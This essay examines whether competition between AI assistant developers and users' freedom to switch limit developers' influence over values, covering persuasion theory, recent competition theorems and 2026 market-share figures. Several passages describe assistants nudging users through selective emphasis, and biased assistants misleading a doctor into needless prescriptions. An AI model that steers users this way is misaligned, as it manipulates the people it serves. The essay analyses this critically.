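# Market competition and user exit as checks on AI developers' influence over values

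## The argument that competition makes value influence harmless

An AI assistant is a general-purpose product that people consult in conversation, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Its developer is the company that trains the underlying model and decides how the assistant behaves. People use assistants to fix spreadsheets, but they also ask whether to forgive a brother or what they owe an employer. An assistant can't usefully answer questions like those last two without treating some things as more important than others. Value influence is the effect of an assistant's answers on what its users believe to be good, right or worth doing.

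Values get into an assistant at several points. Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold* (2024) described two of them, the training data and a later stage in which the developer rates the model's answers as more or less desirable. Earlier platforms, such as the PC and the smartphone, also led to disputes, over matters such as map borders and app-store rules, but these were peripheral to the product. An AI pioneer whom Axios did not name called AI the first technology platform to come "embedded with values and biases". Developers also write rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic cited "the outsized role we as developers play in selecting these values" as a reason for trying to draw up a constitution from the preferences of people outside the company.

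### A small nudge, many times over

Suppose a woman with a secure job asks an AI assistant whether she should resign to look after her father, who can no longer live alone. One assistant starts with what her father needs and what children owe their parents, then works out how she could live on less. A rival starts with her pension and the danger of exhaustion, asks her to picture her life in ten years, and mentions paid carers as the usual solution. Both answers are accurate and end by telling her that the choice is hers. But the first presents caring for him as the normal course, which she would need a reason to refuse, and the second presents staying at work in the same way. Neither developer need have intended this. A few raters who liked answers about self-fulfilment could have produced the second assistant's emphasis.

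Either answer would be unremarkable from a friend, but an assistant's answer becomes a problem at scale. Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 million people use one assistant, one in a thousand of them asks this question each year, and the order in which it lists the considerations changes the decision of 2% of those who ask. Then 10,000 people a year would change course, all in the same direction. If 10,000 different friends gave the advice, they would lean in different directions, and much of their influence would cancel out.

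Developers have voiced this worry themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in September 2025 that he loses sleep over "very small decisions" about how a model behaves, because they probably affect hundreds of millions of people, as Roytburg reported in *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’* (2025). He gave a deliberately trivial example, that people had already picked up ChatGPT's cadence and its fondness for em dashes in their own writing. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that because an assistant talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. It also lists "homogenization of views" as something to avoid.

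### Leaving and complaining

The usual terms for what a dissatisfied user can do come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving a supplier, with or without switching to a rival. Voice means complaining or protesting to change the supplier from within. A user who moves from ChatGPT to Claude over an answer she disliked has exited, and so has one who gives up assistants altogether. A user who writes to OpenAI about the same answer is using voice. Altman described examples of voice in his interview with Carlson. In The Singju Post's transcript, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Interview on The Tucker Carlson Show* (2025), he recalls cases where OpenAI thought the decision to block something was easy, and users convinced the company that it was also blocking something important.

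The competition argument holds that concentrated value influence is harmless when rival assistants have differing values and users are free to switch between them. It relies mainly on exit, although Hirschman himself gave much attention to the ways exit can fail. A good advocate would argue roughly as follows. No assistant can be neutral about the woman's choice, so somebody's ordering of duty and self-realisation will influence the answer she gets. If one authority fixed that ordering for everybody, it would create the concentration that people fear and give it official approval. It is better for several developers to offer different orderings. Users who dislike one will leave, and users who stay will have chosen it, much as a reader chooses a Catholic newspaper or a socialist one. A developer that tries to bend its users to its own purposes will lose them. A huge audience then shows only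 that many people find the advice good, and the developer keeps that audience only for as long as they do.

### Mill's warehouse

Much of this argument is old. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wanted "different experiments of living" so that practice could show what each way of life is worth. He accepted that other people's customs are evidence about how to live and deserve some deference. But those people's experience may have been too narrow, they may have misinterpreted it, or it may be sound but not suit the person deciding. Mill also argued that following even a good custom only because it is the custom does not develop a person's judgment, because people exercise judgment only when they choose.

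Mill also made a historical argument, which comes closest to the modern one. He credited Europe's progress to its "plurality of paths". Classes and nations took different paths, and each would gladly have forced the others onto its own. Hardly any succeeded for long, and in time each accepted the good that the others offered. This process doesn't require goodwill, but it does require that no group prevail over the rest.

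Mill only partly supports this argument. He listed the growth of commerce, along with schooling and better communications, among the forces making people alike. He also observed that the public of his day had its thinking done for it through the newspapers, by men much like themselves, even though Victorian England had many rival newspapers.

The related idea of a marketplace of ideas concerns truth more than ways of living. It holds that true opinions will win out if people can compare them freely with false ones. John Milton argued along these lines in *Areopagitica* (1644), as Mill did later, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes brought the image of the market into American law in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919). The image fits AI assistants imperfectly because it assumes a buyer who sees competing ideas side by side, while someone who asks one assistant sees only one answer.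 Someone deciding whether to resign from a job also can't try both resigning and staying and then compare the two lives.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has applied this idea to AI assistants by comparing them to the press. He told a British parliamentary group in January 2026 that people will need many different assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of news media", in testimony that forms the basis of CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026). According to TechCentral.ie, he has also said that no assistant can truly speak the truth, and he compares having many assistants to having a diverse press, which contributes to a balanced picture of reality. The comparison covers two benefits. A reader can check several newspapers against each other, and a country can gain from having several even if each person reads only one, because no editor then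 reaches the whole public. But LeCun was describing what he thinks the world needs rather than what it has, and in the same testimony he called the capture of information by a few companies' proprietary systems the biggest risk he sees in the future of AI.

Could a single assistant supply the variety instead? A man can get a coat to fit, Mill remarked, if a tailor makes it to his measure or if he has "a whole warehouseful to choose from", and a life is no easier to fit than a coat. Competition is the warehouse. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, work on something nearer to the tailor, and define three ways in which one model could be plural:

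- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out every reasonable answer to a question, including both sides of the woman's dilemma. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.
- A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user picks, Confucian or feminist, say.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would. If 60% of Danes would tell her to keep the job, so would 60% of its answers.

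Any of these might serve her better than a large selection of inflexible assistants. But someone must still decide which answers count as reasonable, which perspectives to offer and which population to copy. For a commercial assistant, that is normally the developer, and competition adds a second developer who may decide differently.

### Who shapes the values

Mill explains why variety is worth having, but not why companies would supply it. Barnett (2024) argues in *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that companies usually cater to what their customers want, and that those that don't generally lose out to companies that will. He expects market forces and regulation to shape the values of AI systems more than developers' own values do, and thinks this had already begun with commercial products such as GPT-4. He is arguing against the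 belief that the first team to build an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of the mental work people do, would settle its values more or less alone. If Barnett is right, the moral character of someone like Altman matters less than many people suppose, and the structure of the market and the institutions that govern AI matter more.

In the essay, Barnett assumed that developers will solve the technical problem of alignment, which is getting a system to hold the values they intend. He granted that economies of scale will probably concentrate AI development in a few firms, making a leading developer harder to unseat, and that in the extreme case a government might take over development as a monopoly. He also granted that developers may become rich enough to wield disproportionate political power. These points gave him reason to care "somewhat" about developers' motives,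 but he did not treat those motives as the main force. One reader commented on the essay that powerful AI might itself shift power towards the people who build it, since they have the expertise and would move first.

Altman's account of his job partly fits Barnett's picture. He told Carlson that ChatGPT should reflect the collective moral view of its user base, and that it allows plenty of things he personally disagrees with. But according to The Singju Post's transcript, he also said that he or OpenAI's board can overrule decisions about how the model behaves. And if several developers all aim for the average view of much the same public, each may please its customers but offer them little choice.

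Barnett's claim concerns who shapes the values, and it leaves open whether the result is good for users or anyone else. A product shaped by customers' wishes can still harm them and other people, as cigarettes do.

### Six conditions

To get from "customers shape the values" to "the influence is harmless", the competition argument needs all of the following to hold.

1. Several suppliers exist. A user who wants to leave must have somewhere to go, and the rival must be good enough at everyday work that she does not have to give up a capable tool in order to escape a preachy one.

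2. Their values differ. Ten assistants that all put the woman's career before her father's care give her the same answer ten times.

3. Users can tell. She has to recognise that the answer leans, and have some idea of what a rival would have told her. An assistant that refuses outright or lectures her is easy to spot. One that mentions the pension before the father is not.

4. Leaving is cheap. The switching cost is whatever a user loses or must spend by changing assistant, in money, effort, stored context or attachment. An assistant that has helped her for two years knows about the father, the mortgage and the difficult sister.

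5. Departures push developers towards users' considered interests. Customers can reward the wrong thing. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separated several goals that an AI system might serve, among them a person's instructions, her revealed preferences (what her behaviour shows she wants), her ideal preferences (roughly, what she would want if well informed and thinking clearly) and her interests. Exit transmits revealed preferences. If the woman stays with whichever assistant tells her she has already decided well, developers will learn to tell people that.

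6. The sum of private choices protects what the public has at stake. Each user might be content with her own assistant while the country as a whole drifts towards leaving the old to paid carers, or towards expecting daughters to give up work. Nobody chose that outcome, and people who never use an assistant live with it as well. The philosopher Seth Lazar's concern with aggregated power belongs here.

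The first four conditions concern whether users can leave, while the fifth concerns what their leaving leads to. The fifth could fail even in a market with dozens of suppliers and no switching costs. It might even fail faster there, because a developer that told users something unwelcome would quickly lose them.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The term "competition argument" covers two different conclusions. The weak one is that competition limits abuse, because a developer that exploits its users crudely enough will lose many of them, and the prospect of that loss restrains it. The strong one is that competition makes concentrated influence harmless, so the public has no further reason to worry about whose values the big assistants carry. The strong conclusion requires all six conditions, but the weak one can hold when they are only partly met. It needs a tolerable rival, a kind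 of abuse that users notice and mind, and enough users willing to switch.

Call a systematic lean in an assistant's answers on contested moral or political questions a slant. An obvious slant can lose a developer far more users than a subtle one. Let N be the number of users, p the share who notice the slant and mind it, q the share of those who leave because of it, and v what each user is worth to the developer. The slant then costs the developer N × p × q × v, and a developer that cares only about money will drop the slant when this cost exceeds what it gains from it. Suppose again that there are 500 million users, with invented values for p and q. If the assistant endorsed a candidate in every conversation, half its users might object and a fifth of those might leave, a loss of 50 million people. If it only mentioned the pension before the father, one user in a thousand might object and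 one in twenty of those might leave. The developer would then lose 25,000 people, and a company of that size would have trouble distinguishing them from ordinary turnover.

Defenders of the strong conclusion have three replies. A slant too faint for users to notice may also be too faint to do them much harm. Rivals and journalists have their own reasons to look for slants and publicise them, which raises p for everyone. A watchful minority can also protect the rest, because a developer that cannot tell which users are paying attention has to treat all of them as if they were. The first reply conflicts with Altman's original worry, which was about small decisions, because a nudge that is negligible for each person, and so gives no one a reason to leave, can still move thousands of people the same way.

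Someone who accepts the strong conclusion can leave the values of assistants to the market and ask governments only to keep the market open. Under the weak conclusion, competition is one restraint among several. That is closer to Barnett's own position, since he included regulation alongside market forces from the start.

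## How rivalry between biased assistants could protect a user

The strong conclusion has a mathematical version in which no developer shares the user's aims or even wishes her well, yet she ends up nearly as well off as if one did. She is protected because the developers are biased in different directions. The theory grew out of a branch of economics that studies how one person can steer another using only honest information.

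### Persuading a judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially believe there is a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the just verdict, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can choose which kind of investigation to run but must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

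Without an investigation, the judge acquits because innocence is more likely. A perfect investigation would win the prosecutor a conviction 30% of the time. He does better with a less accurate one that always implicates a guilty defendant and implicates an innocent one with probability 3/7. It implicates 60% of defendants (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), and exactly half of those are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict if she resolves ties that way. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. She is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone, so the investigation benefits only the prosecutor, even though he told no lies.

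An assistant could steer a user in the same way, by being accurate about everything it mentions and selective about what it mentions.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that, in general, competition between persuaders can either increase or reduce the information they reveal. But if each persuader can add to whatever the others have revealed, which is roughly the paper's condition, they never reveal less by competing than they would by colluding, whatever their aims. In a trial, for example, a defence lawyer who can order any test the prosecutor can, and better ones, meets this condition, but one without access to the laboratory may not.

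Other results are mostly encouraging. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, Au and Kawai (2020) model persuaders who compete for one person's business. Each discloses more as the number of persuaders grows, but they disclose everything only as that number approaches infinity. In Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment, reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, two rivals speaking publicly one after the other revealed more in total than a single persuader did. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) proved in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* that a listener who can pick just one persuader gets the full value of the information whenever the persuaders are even slightly unsure of one another's preferences.

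### One user and several developers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI assistants. A user, Alice, must choose an action a. Her utility u(a, y), a number from 0 to 1, depends on her action and on a state of the world y that she can't see, such as what is wrong with a patient. There are k developers, and developer i has its own utility Uᵢ(a, y), which also depends on what Alice does. Alice has some private information, but she has a reason to consult the assistants because they have information she lacks.

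The game runs in this order:

1. Every developer commits, at the same time as the others, to a conversation rule, which fixes how its assistant will reply to anything Alice might write. This stands for training a model and releasing it.
2. Alice sees the rules and decides how to use the assistants.
3. Chance settles the state of the world and what each side knows about it.
4. Alice converses, updates her beliefs and acts. Everyone then receives the utility that her action brings.

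The theorems compare Alice's utility at the Nash equilibria of this game with U\*, the utility she would get from a single assistant whose developer wanted exactly what she wants. At a Nash equilibrium, no developer could do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs.

Everything depends on the market alignment condition. It requires non-negative weights w₁, …, wₖ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

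|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

The condition is that some weighted average of what the developers want is within ε of what Alice wants, up to a constant. No single developer has to be close to her, but her preferences must lie somewhere between theirs. Nobody needs to know the weights, as long as they exist. Adding a developer cannot make the condition harder to meet, because its weight can be zero.

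### Why misleading her doesn't pay

The simplest of the three main theorems covers a user who looks over all the assistants and then uses only the best one, as an employer might before signing a contract. In every equilibrium she gets at least U\* − 2ε.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Alice were getting less than that. Any developer could then switch to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned developer would choose. Alice would move to that developer because the rule offers her more than she has now, and the outcome would be the same whichever developer switched. But in an equilibrium no developer gains by switching, so the aligned outcome gives none of them higher utility than the present one. It therefore can't give a higher value for any weighted average of their utilities either. One such average is within ε of Alice's own utility. It could overstate her utility in one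 outcome by ε and understate it in the other by ε, so the aligned outcome can be better for her by at most 2ε, which contradicts the starting assumption.

In the other two theorems, she can consult every assistant before acting. The first of these gives the same bound, U\* − 2ε, but only if an aligned assistant could tell her enough to identify her best action. Otherwise it might matter which developer made the switch, and the proof would fail.

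The remaining theorem allows for a less calculating user. She reports her honest estimates in each round of conversation, then picks better options more often than worse ones, but not always the best. The theorem assumes that her information and the assistants' overlap more than they complement each other. Its guarantee is further weakened by her imprecise choices and by what she fails to learn. The loss from what she fails to learn shrinks very slowly as the conversation continues. With three options and a 1% allowance for conversations that never reach agreement, the paper's formula requires about 60 quadrillion rounds to reduce just the main part of that loss to 0.1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a chat of twenty messages, although this is a worst-case bound and real conversations may inform people far faster.

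It also matters that the developers respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with another judge, who gets 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one, in a case where guilt has probability 2/3. The prosecutor's and defence lawyer's utilities add up to hers. If each plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer makes half of the guilty cases indistinguishable from the innocent ones. Even after combining what both tell her, the judge averages 5/3 out of a possible 2. So asking two biased assistants and comparing their answers is not enough to get the theorem's result. The developers must also expect to lose influence over the user to a better-behaved rival.

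### Two drug companies

Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor who consults medical assistants built or sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover, other things being equal, but it also wants to sell its own drug. Write u for the doctor's utility and b for the first company's bias. If a sale for one company is a lost sale for the other, then

U₁ = u + b and U₂ = u − b,

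and the plain average of the two is u. The opposed biases cancel and ε is zero.

In an example with invented numbers, drug A is best for 40% of patients, drug B for 30%, and rest without any drug for the other 30%. The right treatment is worth 0.6 to the doctor, and a wrong one is worth 0.4. Each company gains 0.3 when she prescribes its drug and loses 0.3 when she prescribes its rival's.

Suppose first that only company A has an assistant. The assistant prefers drug A for every patient, even those who need rest (0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, against 0.6), so its advice is useless to the doctor. She therefore chooses the treatment most likely to be right, which is drug A, and averages 0.48.

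Now company B enters the market. While she prescribes drug A to everyone, company B averages 0.18. If it offers an assistant that tells her the truth, she switches to it and company B's average rises to 0.57. So a market with only uninformative assistants cannot last. The theorem implies that she gets the full 0.6 in every equilibrium, even though neither company's aims have become more honest.

Suppose the companies also share a bias, s. Both gain a further 0.1 whenever she prescribes any drug, perhaps because each hopes that patients will get used to taking pills.

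| Treatment | Company A's total bias | Company B's total bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Drug B | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is now u + s, and the second company does not cancel s. The guarantee falls by the gap between what s adds to the most favoured action and to the least favoured one, which is 0.1 here. The constant c can offset half of this gap, leaving ε at 0.05, and the theorem subtracts 2ε, so the doctor is guaranteed 0.5 instead of 0.6. A shared bias weakens the guarantee only if it favours some actions or states over others. If both companies gained 0.1 whatever she prescribed, including rest, c would offset all of it and the guarantee would stay at 0.6.

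In this example the doctor still gets 0.6 in every equilibrium, so a weaker guarantee is not evidence of harm. Averaged over the two companies, a needless drug is worth 0.5 (0.4 + 0.1) and rest for a patient who needs it is worth 0.6, so at least one company always gains by replacing a misleading assistant with a truthful one.

The doctor is harmed when the companies share a large bias and their interests don't differ. Suppose each gains 0.3 from any prescription, no matter whose drug it is. Both then prefer a needless drug (0.7) to needed rest (0.6). Both can offer assistants that perfectly distinguish drug A patients from drug B patients but recommend drug A to everyone who needs rest. The doctor then averages 0.54, and three patients in ten take a drug they don't need. Neither company gains by telling her, so being able to switch freely between them doesn't help her.

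### How close models come to the condition

A user's aims might lie between the developers' aims because the developers have opposed commercial interests, or because their errors are random. If every developer aims at what Alice wants and misses in its own random direction, the misses average out, and Collina and colleagues calculate how many developers are enough. For a problem like the doctor's, with three treatments and three conditions, an ε of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, their formula gives 295 developers whose errors are independent of one another. That many is sufficient, though fewer may be enough. Nobody expects there to be 295 frontier developers, and it is doubtful that their errors would be independent, for reasons that the evidence on value convergence, the tendency of different developers' models to judge alike, will show.

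The same researchers tested the condition on three datasets. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, they had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, score 1,000 scenarios from 0 to 100 while answering as an ordinary person who relies on gut feeling. These scores represented the user's values. A larger model then reworded the instruction in 100 ways, and the resulting personas represented imperfectly aligned assistants. For MovieLens, a film-rating dataset, the target was the average rating real people gave each film, again with 100 personas. The researchers searched for the non-negative weighting of personas that came closest to the target, then checked it on questions they had not used in the search.

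With all 100 personas available, the best weighting had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single persona's on ETHICS and about 75% lower on MovieLens. It used only about 18 of the personas on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. Personas with very different outlooks, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, or fans of different film genres, gave similar results.

These results show that a mixture can beat its best member. They are limited evidence about a market, because every persona was the same model under a different instruction, and so was the "human" on ETHICS. The MovieLens result also fits poorly with the noise explanation. If the personas had made independent errors, their plain average should have done well, but it did worse than the best single persona, which suggests that many of them were wrong in the same way.

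The third test, which comes closer to the question, uses OpinionQA, a dataset that pairs Americans' answers to Pew Research surveys with the answers of nine language models, all from 2023 or earlier. For 50 random respondents from each survey panel, the test measures how well a weighted mixture of the models' answers can reproduce each person's answers. The best mixture consistently beat the best single model, and the fit generally improved with more models. But all three tests measure average error, while the theorem requires the condition to hold for every action and state that could come up in the game. The average error can be small even if all the models lean the same way on a few questions.

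The paper's simulations of the game used small tables of 3 to 6 states and up to six developers. They covered both the worst equilibrium for Alice and the outcome when developers took turns adjusting their rules until none wanted to change. She never did worse than the theorem's bound. In some cases she did exactly as badly as it allows, so the bound can't be tightened in general, but usually she did better. Going from one developer to two brought her a significant gain in most cases. This supports the competition argument, since it suggests that a few rivals can help a user a lot if they differ in the right ways.

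### Many users at once

Alice has one set of aims, but real users' aims differ. The sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), gives each user her own utility and examines whether competition can serve all of them. The answer depends on whether a developer can treat users differently. In the personalised game, the developer commits to a separate conversation rule for each user, as it might for an assistant with accounts and memory. In the anonymous game, it commits to one public rule for everybody, as with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or anonymous access to a model through a programming interface.

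The weak market alignment condition requires that each developer's utility split into separate parts, one for each user's action, and that each user's utility be close to a non-negative mixture of the parts that concern her. Under this condition, every user in the personalised game gets close to what a perfectly aligned assistant could give her. Because developers may know different things here, the comparison is with an aligned assistant that uses only what they all know. The earlier proof applies to each user separately. If one user were badly served, some developer would gain by making her a better offer, and could do so without changing anything for the others.

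This reasoning fails when a developer must use one public rule, because it cannot inform one user without informing all of them. The paper's counterexample has two developers and two users, each of whom must find the right one of 25 options. Finding it is worth 1 to a user and abstaining is worth 0.05. A blind guess is worth only 0.04, so a user without information abstains. Developer 1 gains 1/3 if user 1 gets it right and 2/3 if user 2 abstains. Developer 2 gains the same amounts with the users swapped. If both assistants reveal nothing, each developer gets 2/3. If either publicly reveals the answer, both users get it right and each developer gets only 1/3. Both therefore stay silent, and each user gets 0.05 out of a possible 1.

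If the developers can personalise, they no longer stay silent. Developer 1 privately tells user 1 the answer, hoping that user 2 remains ignorant, and developer 2 does the reverse. Both users learn the answer, and each developer gets 1/3, half of what it got when both stayed silent. The paper compares this with a classic result of Thisse and Vives (1988), in which firms that can charge each customer a different price compete away their profits.

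One public model can still serve everyone under a strong market alignment condition. This condition reverses the earlier mixture, requiring each developer's utility to be close to a non-negative mixture of its users' utilities and every user to have some weight with at least one developer. Such a developer may favour some users over others but has almost no aims beyond theirs, which is a lot to ask of a company. It is enough for a subset of developers to meet either condition, but under the strong one the theorems also require either that a single rule, such as revealing everything, is best for all users at once, or that the assistant can spend its first round asking who the user is with little loss. The guarantee is also more fragile, because a newcomer with unusual aims can destroy existing users' guarantees in the anonymous game but not in the personalised one.

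A test of both conditions on OpinionQA treated demographic groups as the users and language models as the developers. Errors were roughly 30–40% larger under the strong condition than under the weak one. This comparison is rough because the weak test predicts groups' opinions from models' opinions, while the strong test does the reverse. A bigger problem is probably that the strong guarantee divides the error by the weight a group has with the developer that favours it most, and a neglected group has a tiny weight. With a single model, this division multiplied the error for the worst-served group by about 7 at best and by more than 10,000 at worst. If the error were 0.05, even a factor of 7 would subtract 0.7 from a guarantee that runs from 0 to 1. Using two or three models together reduced the factor by orders of magnitude. Among ideological groups, very conservative respondents were consistently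 the hardest to match, even under the weak condition.

The model leaves out some drawbacks of personalisation. A user loses something by leaving an assistant that knows her well enough to make her a private offer. And if each person sees only her own version of an assistant, journalists and rivals will find it harder to spot a slant on everyone's behalf.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems rest on several assumptions about users and developers, and Collina and colleagues call their own analysis highly stylised.

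- Users can evaluate each assistant. Alice knows the conversation rules, or has learnt them from experience, and works out correctly how well each would serve her over all the problems she might bring to it. Whether people can do this for advice about their own lives is a separate matter.

- Users choose freely. Alice moves to a better assistant for any gain, however small. If moving costs her an amount t, the proof still works, but it protects her only down to U\* minus t or 2ε, whichever is larger.

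- Developers care about what users do. The developers in the model want Alice to act in certain ways, and they feel the effects of her action even when she uses a rival's assistant. A company that wanted only subscriptions would not fit. With no stake in her actions, it would have no reason within the model to offer her anything better. In reality it would compete for her custom, and whether that helps her depends on what she rewards.

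- Developers commit, and the market settles. The authors defend commitment on the ground that a released model has fixed weights, and they expect it to describe reality less well as assistants come to carry more over from one session to the next. They also note that equilibria of such games are computationally hard to find, even in simpler settings.

- Users' aims stay fixed. Alice's utility is the same after the conversation as before it, and the assistants change only her beliefs about the world.

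The last assumption is the most serious one for value influence. Kamenica's (2019) review defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, as distinct from changing what people prefer to do through incentives such as payments or threats. Moral advice doesn't fit neatly into either category. An assistant that mentions the pension before the father may tell the woman nothing new about either, but may change how much each matters to her. The theorems assume that her aims stay the same and measure her outcome by them. If a year of such conversations changed her aims, the theorems would give no way to decide whether to use the earlier or the later ones. Using the later ones would make an assistant that had brought her round to its own aims look perfectly aligned.

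## How concentrated the market for assistants is

The competition argument assumes that dissatisfied users have rivals to turn to. It may not take many, since adding a second developer usually helped the user a good deal in Collina and colleagues' simulations. In May 2026 ChatGPT had 1.11 billion monthly users (46.4% of the market), Gemini 662 million (27.7%) and Claude 245 million (10.3%), according to figures from the market-research firm Sensor Tower in Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*. Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot each had between 1.6% and 3.3%. Other firms count differently, and their estimates of ChatGPT's share in the third quarter of 2026 range from 56% to 95%.

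### What each measure counts

Sensor Tower (2026) counts unique users across an assistant's mobile app and website, so someone who asks one question a month adds as much to the total as someone who uses the assistant every evening.

Similarweb, another analytics firm, estimates that ChatGPT received 56.4% of visits to assistants' websites in September 2026, Gemini 25.0% and Claude 9.6% (Infobae, *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados*, 2026). These figures leave out mobile apps and assistants inside other products, such as Copilot in Windows and Office. Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable* also notes that a visit may be a query of a few seconds or a long working session.

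The marketing agency Graphite adds app sessions to Similarweb's web visits. This makes a large difference because 89% of sessions take place on mobile devices, according to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*. From July to September 2026, ChatGPT had 81.4% of the combined total, Claude 6.8% and Gemini 5%, according to *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). Graphite covers only six assistants, excluding Copilot and Meta AI, and its figure for Gemini may be too low because people also reach Gemini through Android and Google Search.

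Statcounter counts how often people follow links in assistants' answers, using the information browsers normally send websites about where a visitor came from. It put ChatGPT's share of these clicks at 76.85% in April 2026, its lowest on record, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'*. By September the figure was back to 80.48%, according to Clubic's *Chatbots IA, le baromètre de septembre*. Clicks are a poor measure of how much people use assistants for advice, because a long conversation about a sick father may contain no links. Firms' counts also differ widely. Graphite put ChatGPT's share of referrals at 60% in July, while BrightEdge, which sells search-marketing tools, put it at 95.1% in August, according to Clubic's *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA*.

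| What is counted | Period in 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, app and web (Sensor Tower) | May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,064 |
| Website visits (Similarweb) | September | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% | 3,918 |
| Website visits and app sessions (Graphite) | July–September | 81.4% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 6,718 |
| Clicks to other websites (Statcounter) | September | 80.5% | 10.9% | 0.95% | 6,634 |

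### Working out the index

The last column is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers. It is close to zero in a market of many small firms and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. For Sensor Tower's shares it comes to

46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² + 3.3² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.5² + 1.6² ≈ 3,064.

These eight assistants make up 97.8% of the market, and the remaining 2.2% could add at most 5 points to the index. ChatGPT contributes 2,153 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index value. That number is about 3.3 here and about 1.5 on Graphite's figures.

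The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* classifies a market with an index above 1,800 as "highly concentrated". A market split equally among five firms would have an index of 2,000. The market for assistants exceeds the 1,800 threshold on every measure in the table. The guideline is part of the merger guidelines that the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023. The FTC's chairman confirmed in a February 2025 memo that they remained in effect, according to Conversable Economist's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain* (2025), and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* still treated them as current in its review of the third quarter of 2026.

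The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, though the companies can try to rebut the presumption. A merger of firms with shares of a and b percent raises the index by 2ab. If OpenAI bought Copilot, which has 1.6% of users, the index would rise by 148, enough to trigger the presumption.

A high index is a warning about competition in general, and it contains no information about whether the suppliers' values differ.

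### From counting users to counting advice

Sensor Tower also calculates its shares from a total that counts some people more than once. ChatGPT's 46.4% share is its 1.11 billion users divided by about 2.39 billion, the sum of all the assistants' user counts, so anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini in a month is counted twice.

Suppose 100 people use ChatGPT and each ask ten questions a month, but 50 of them put one of the ten to Gemini instead. If we count users, ChatGPT's share is 100 out of 150, or 67%, and the market's HHI is 5,556. If we count questions, ChatGPT's share is 95% and the HHI is 9,050. Neither share shows that ChatGPT reaches all 100 people. In the real market, about four in five users of the leading assistants outside China used ChatGPT in August 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. The overlap between assistants' users helps the competition argument, since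 people who already use two assistants can compare them, but it also makes an HHI based on users look lower than one based on use. Graphite counts sessions in *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* because it could not remove duplicate users from its data.

The best measure of influence over values would be each developer's share of the advice people get about what to do and what matters. Revenue is a poor substitute. OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of their money from coding tools and from companies that connect to their models directly, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* points out. A company that pays Anthropic to check its software adds to Anthropic's revenue, but nobody gets that kind of advice. Visits are a better measure, but they include visits for help with spreadsheets as well as with family decisions. Even the 51.6% of ChatGPT messages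 that OpenAI's researchers classified as "asking" include factual questions, such as who was president after Lincoln.

A rough estimate of how much advice an assistant gives would multiply its number of users by the time each spends with it and the share of that time spent on advice. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports monthly time per user of about 215 minutes for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Combined with the May user counts, these figures give ChatGPT 71% of the time people spend with these three assistants, Gemini 20% and Claude 9%. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* shows a narrower gap in time per user between the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, at 17 and 11 minutes a day, in figures from late 2025.

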